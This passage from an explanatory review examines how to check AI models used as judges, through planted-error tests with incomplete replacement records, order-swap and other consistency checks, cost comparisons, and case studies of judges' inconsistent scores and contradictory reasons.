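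They also wrote correct answers to catch judges that used shortcuts. Some cited the newer document. Others cited the older one, but for a date before its replacement existed. A third kind, the decoys, cited an older document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. The answers with earlier dates proved useful in a pilot. A model with 32 billion parameters objected to almost every old citation, whatever the date, so it would have looked excellent if measured by its catch rate alone.

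In some conditions, the judge also received a line from a record of replacements. With a correct record, the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, but a simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48. The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

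| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Changing the record line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, made little difference. With that wording, Gemini caught 6 errors, GPT-5.5 caught 10, Claude caught 11 and Gemma caught none. A warning that the record might omit replacements reversed most of the decline for every judge except Gemma, but the improvement was statistically significant only for Gemini and GPT-5.5.

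The warning brought back false alarms along with the catches. With the incomplete record alone, Gemini and GPT-5.5 did not wrongly call any of the 48 decoys replaced. With the warning, Gemini did so 6 times and GPT-5.5 8 times, the same as with no record. Shah and colleagues conclude that the warning probably made the judges fall back on the texts rather than helping them weigh the texts against the record.

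The judges may also have caught many of the errors just by noticing that two documents were similar, a shortcut the decoys did not fully rule out. New standards often repeat much of the abstract of the ones they replace. With no record, every decoy the judges wrongly flagged had nearly the same title as the newer document.

### What the reasons added to the planted-error test

Shah and colleagues counted a catch only if the judge objected that the cited document had been replaced. This mattered most for correct answers. Gemini raised some objection to 22 of the 48 answers that cited the newer document, but never claimed that the document was out of date. Counting all objections would have made Gemini look far worse at this task. Short reasons from a fixed list were enough to separate objections about outdated documents from other objections.

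The reasons were much less helpful for finding missed errors. With the incomplete record, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Gemma wrote no objection for any of the errors they missed, and Claude wrote none for 13 of its 15, so in those cases a reviewer would have had no objection to check for weakness or contradiction.

The researchers then let the judges report that the record conflicted with the evidence. Gemini used this option for 14 of the 24 errors, Gemma for 3, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude for none. The judges almost never used it on correct answers. This more specific request for justification therefore revealed many errors that Gemini would otherwise not have reported, but it made little difference for the other three judges.

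### Cost and coverage

Consistency tests are cheap. Feng and colleagues estimate that a full run of Sage, with 19,500 comparisons, costs less than $7 with an inexpensive model. At that rate, rerunning 1,000 comparisons with the answers in reverse order would cost about 36 cents. A person reading the judge's reasons for those 1,000 comparisons, at one minute each, would need nearly 17 hours. A second AI model could read them for far less money, but it might share the judge's faults.

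Swapping the order of the two answers exposes only some of a judge's wrong verdicts. Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 comparisons, the judge picks whichever answer comes first and is right half the time. In the other 800, it gives the same verdict in either order and is right 90% of the time. An order swap flags the 200 unstable verdicts. It catches 100 of the 180 wrong verdicts, a hit rate of 56%, and flags 100 of the 820 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 12%. The operator could look for the other 80 wrong verdicts by reading only the reasons for the 800 stable ones.

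| Check | Extra work | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated grading | One more verdict per item | Chance variation | Any error the judge repeats |
| Order swap | One more verdict per pair | Preference for a position | Preference for length or style |
| Rewording | One more verdict per wording | Sensitivity to the instructions | Any error that survives rewording |
| Scores against choices | Two scores per pair | Conflict between the two formats | Faults that affect both formats |
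| Transitivity | 15 comparisons for six answers | Cycles of preferences | Any fixed but wrong ranking |
| Planted errors | Writing the errors and matching correct answers | Failure to notice a chosen fault | Faults nobody thought to plant |
| Reading reasons | More text and a reader's time | False claims and contradictions | Influences and faults the judge leaves out |

Planted errors estimate how often a judge misses a particular kind of fault, but they do not screen individual verdicts. A small test gives only a rough estimate. A judge that catches 23 of 24 errors could plausibly have a true catch rate as low as 79%. The operator also has to know the judge's working conditions, because a test with a complete record would not have shown how Gemini performed when the record had gaps.

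None of these studies runs both a consistency test and a screen of reasons on the same verdicts and counts the errors each one catches. Akarajaradwong and colleagues come closest, with three AI judges whose scores looked odd. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. The list of scores makes the problem obvious, but someone reading the reasons one at a time would probably have missed it, because they were coherent legal analyses of a suitable length. Grading the answers again might not have revealed it either, since a judge can give the same two scores every time.

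GPT-5.4 Mini's reasons were more revealing. It repeatedly described a student's reasoning as wrong or incomplete, but still placed the answer in the category for good reasoning because the conclusion was correct. A reader could have spotted that contradiction in a single verdict. GPT-5.4 Nano's fault was clearest from comparing its scores for similar answers. It gave 1, 0.5 and 5.5 to the three answers that left out the decisive section.

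These examples suggest that reasons and score patterns can expose different faults, but they don't show how often. The researchers already knew the three judges were unusual, and nobody tested whether a reader without that knowledge would have caught them. A better test would apply each check separately to verdicts with known right answers, then count each check's false alarms and the errors that only the reasons exposed.
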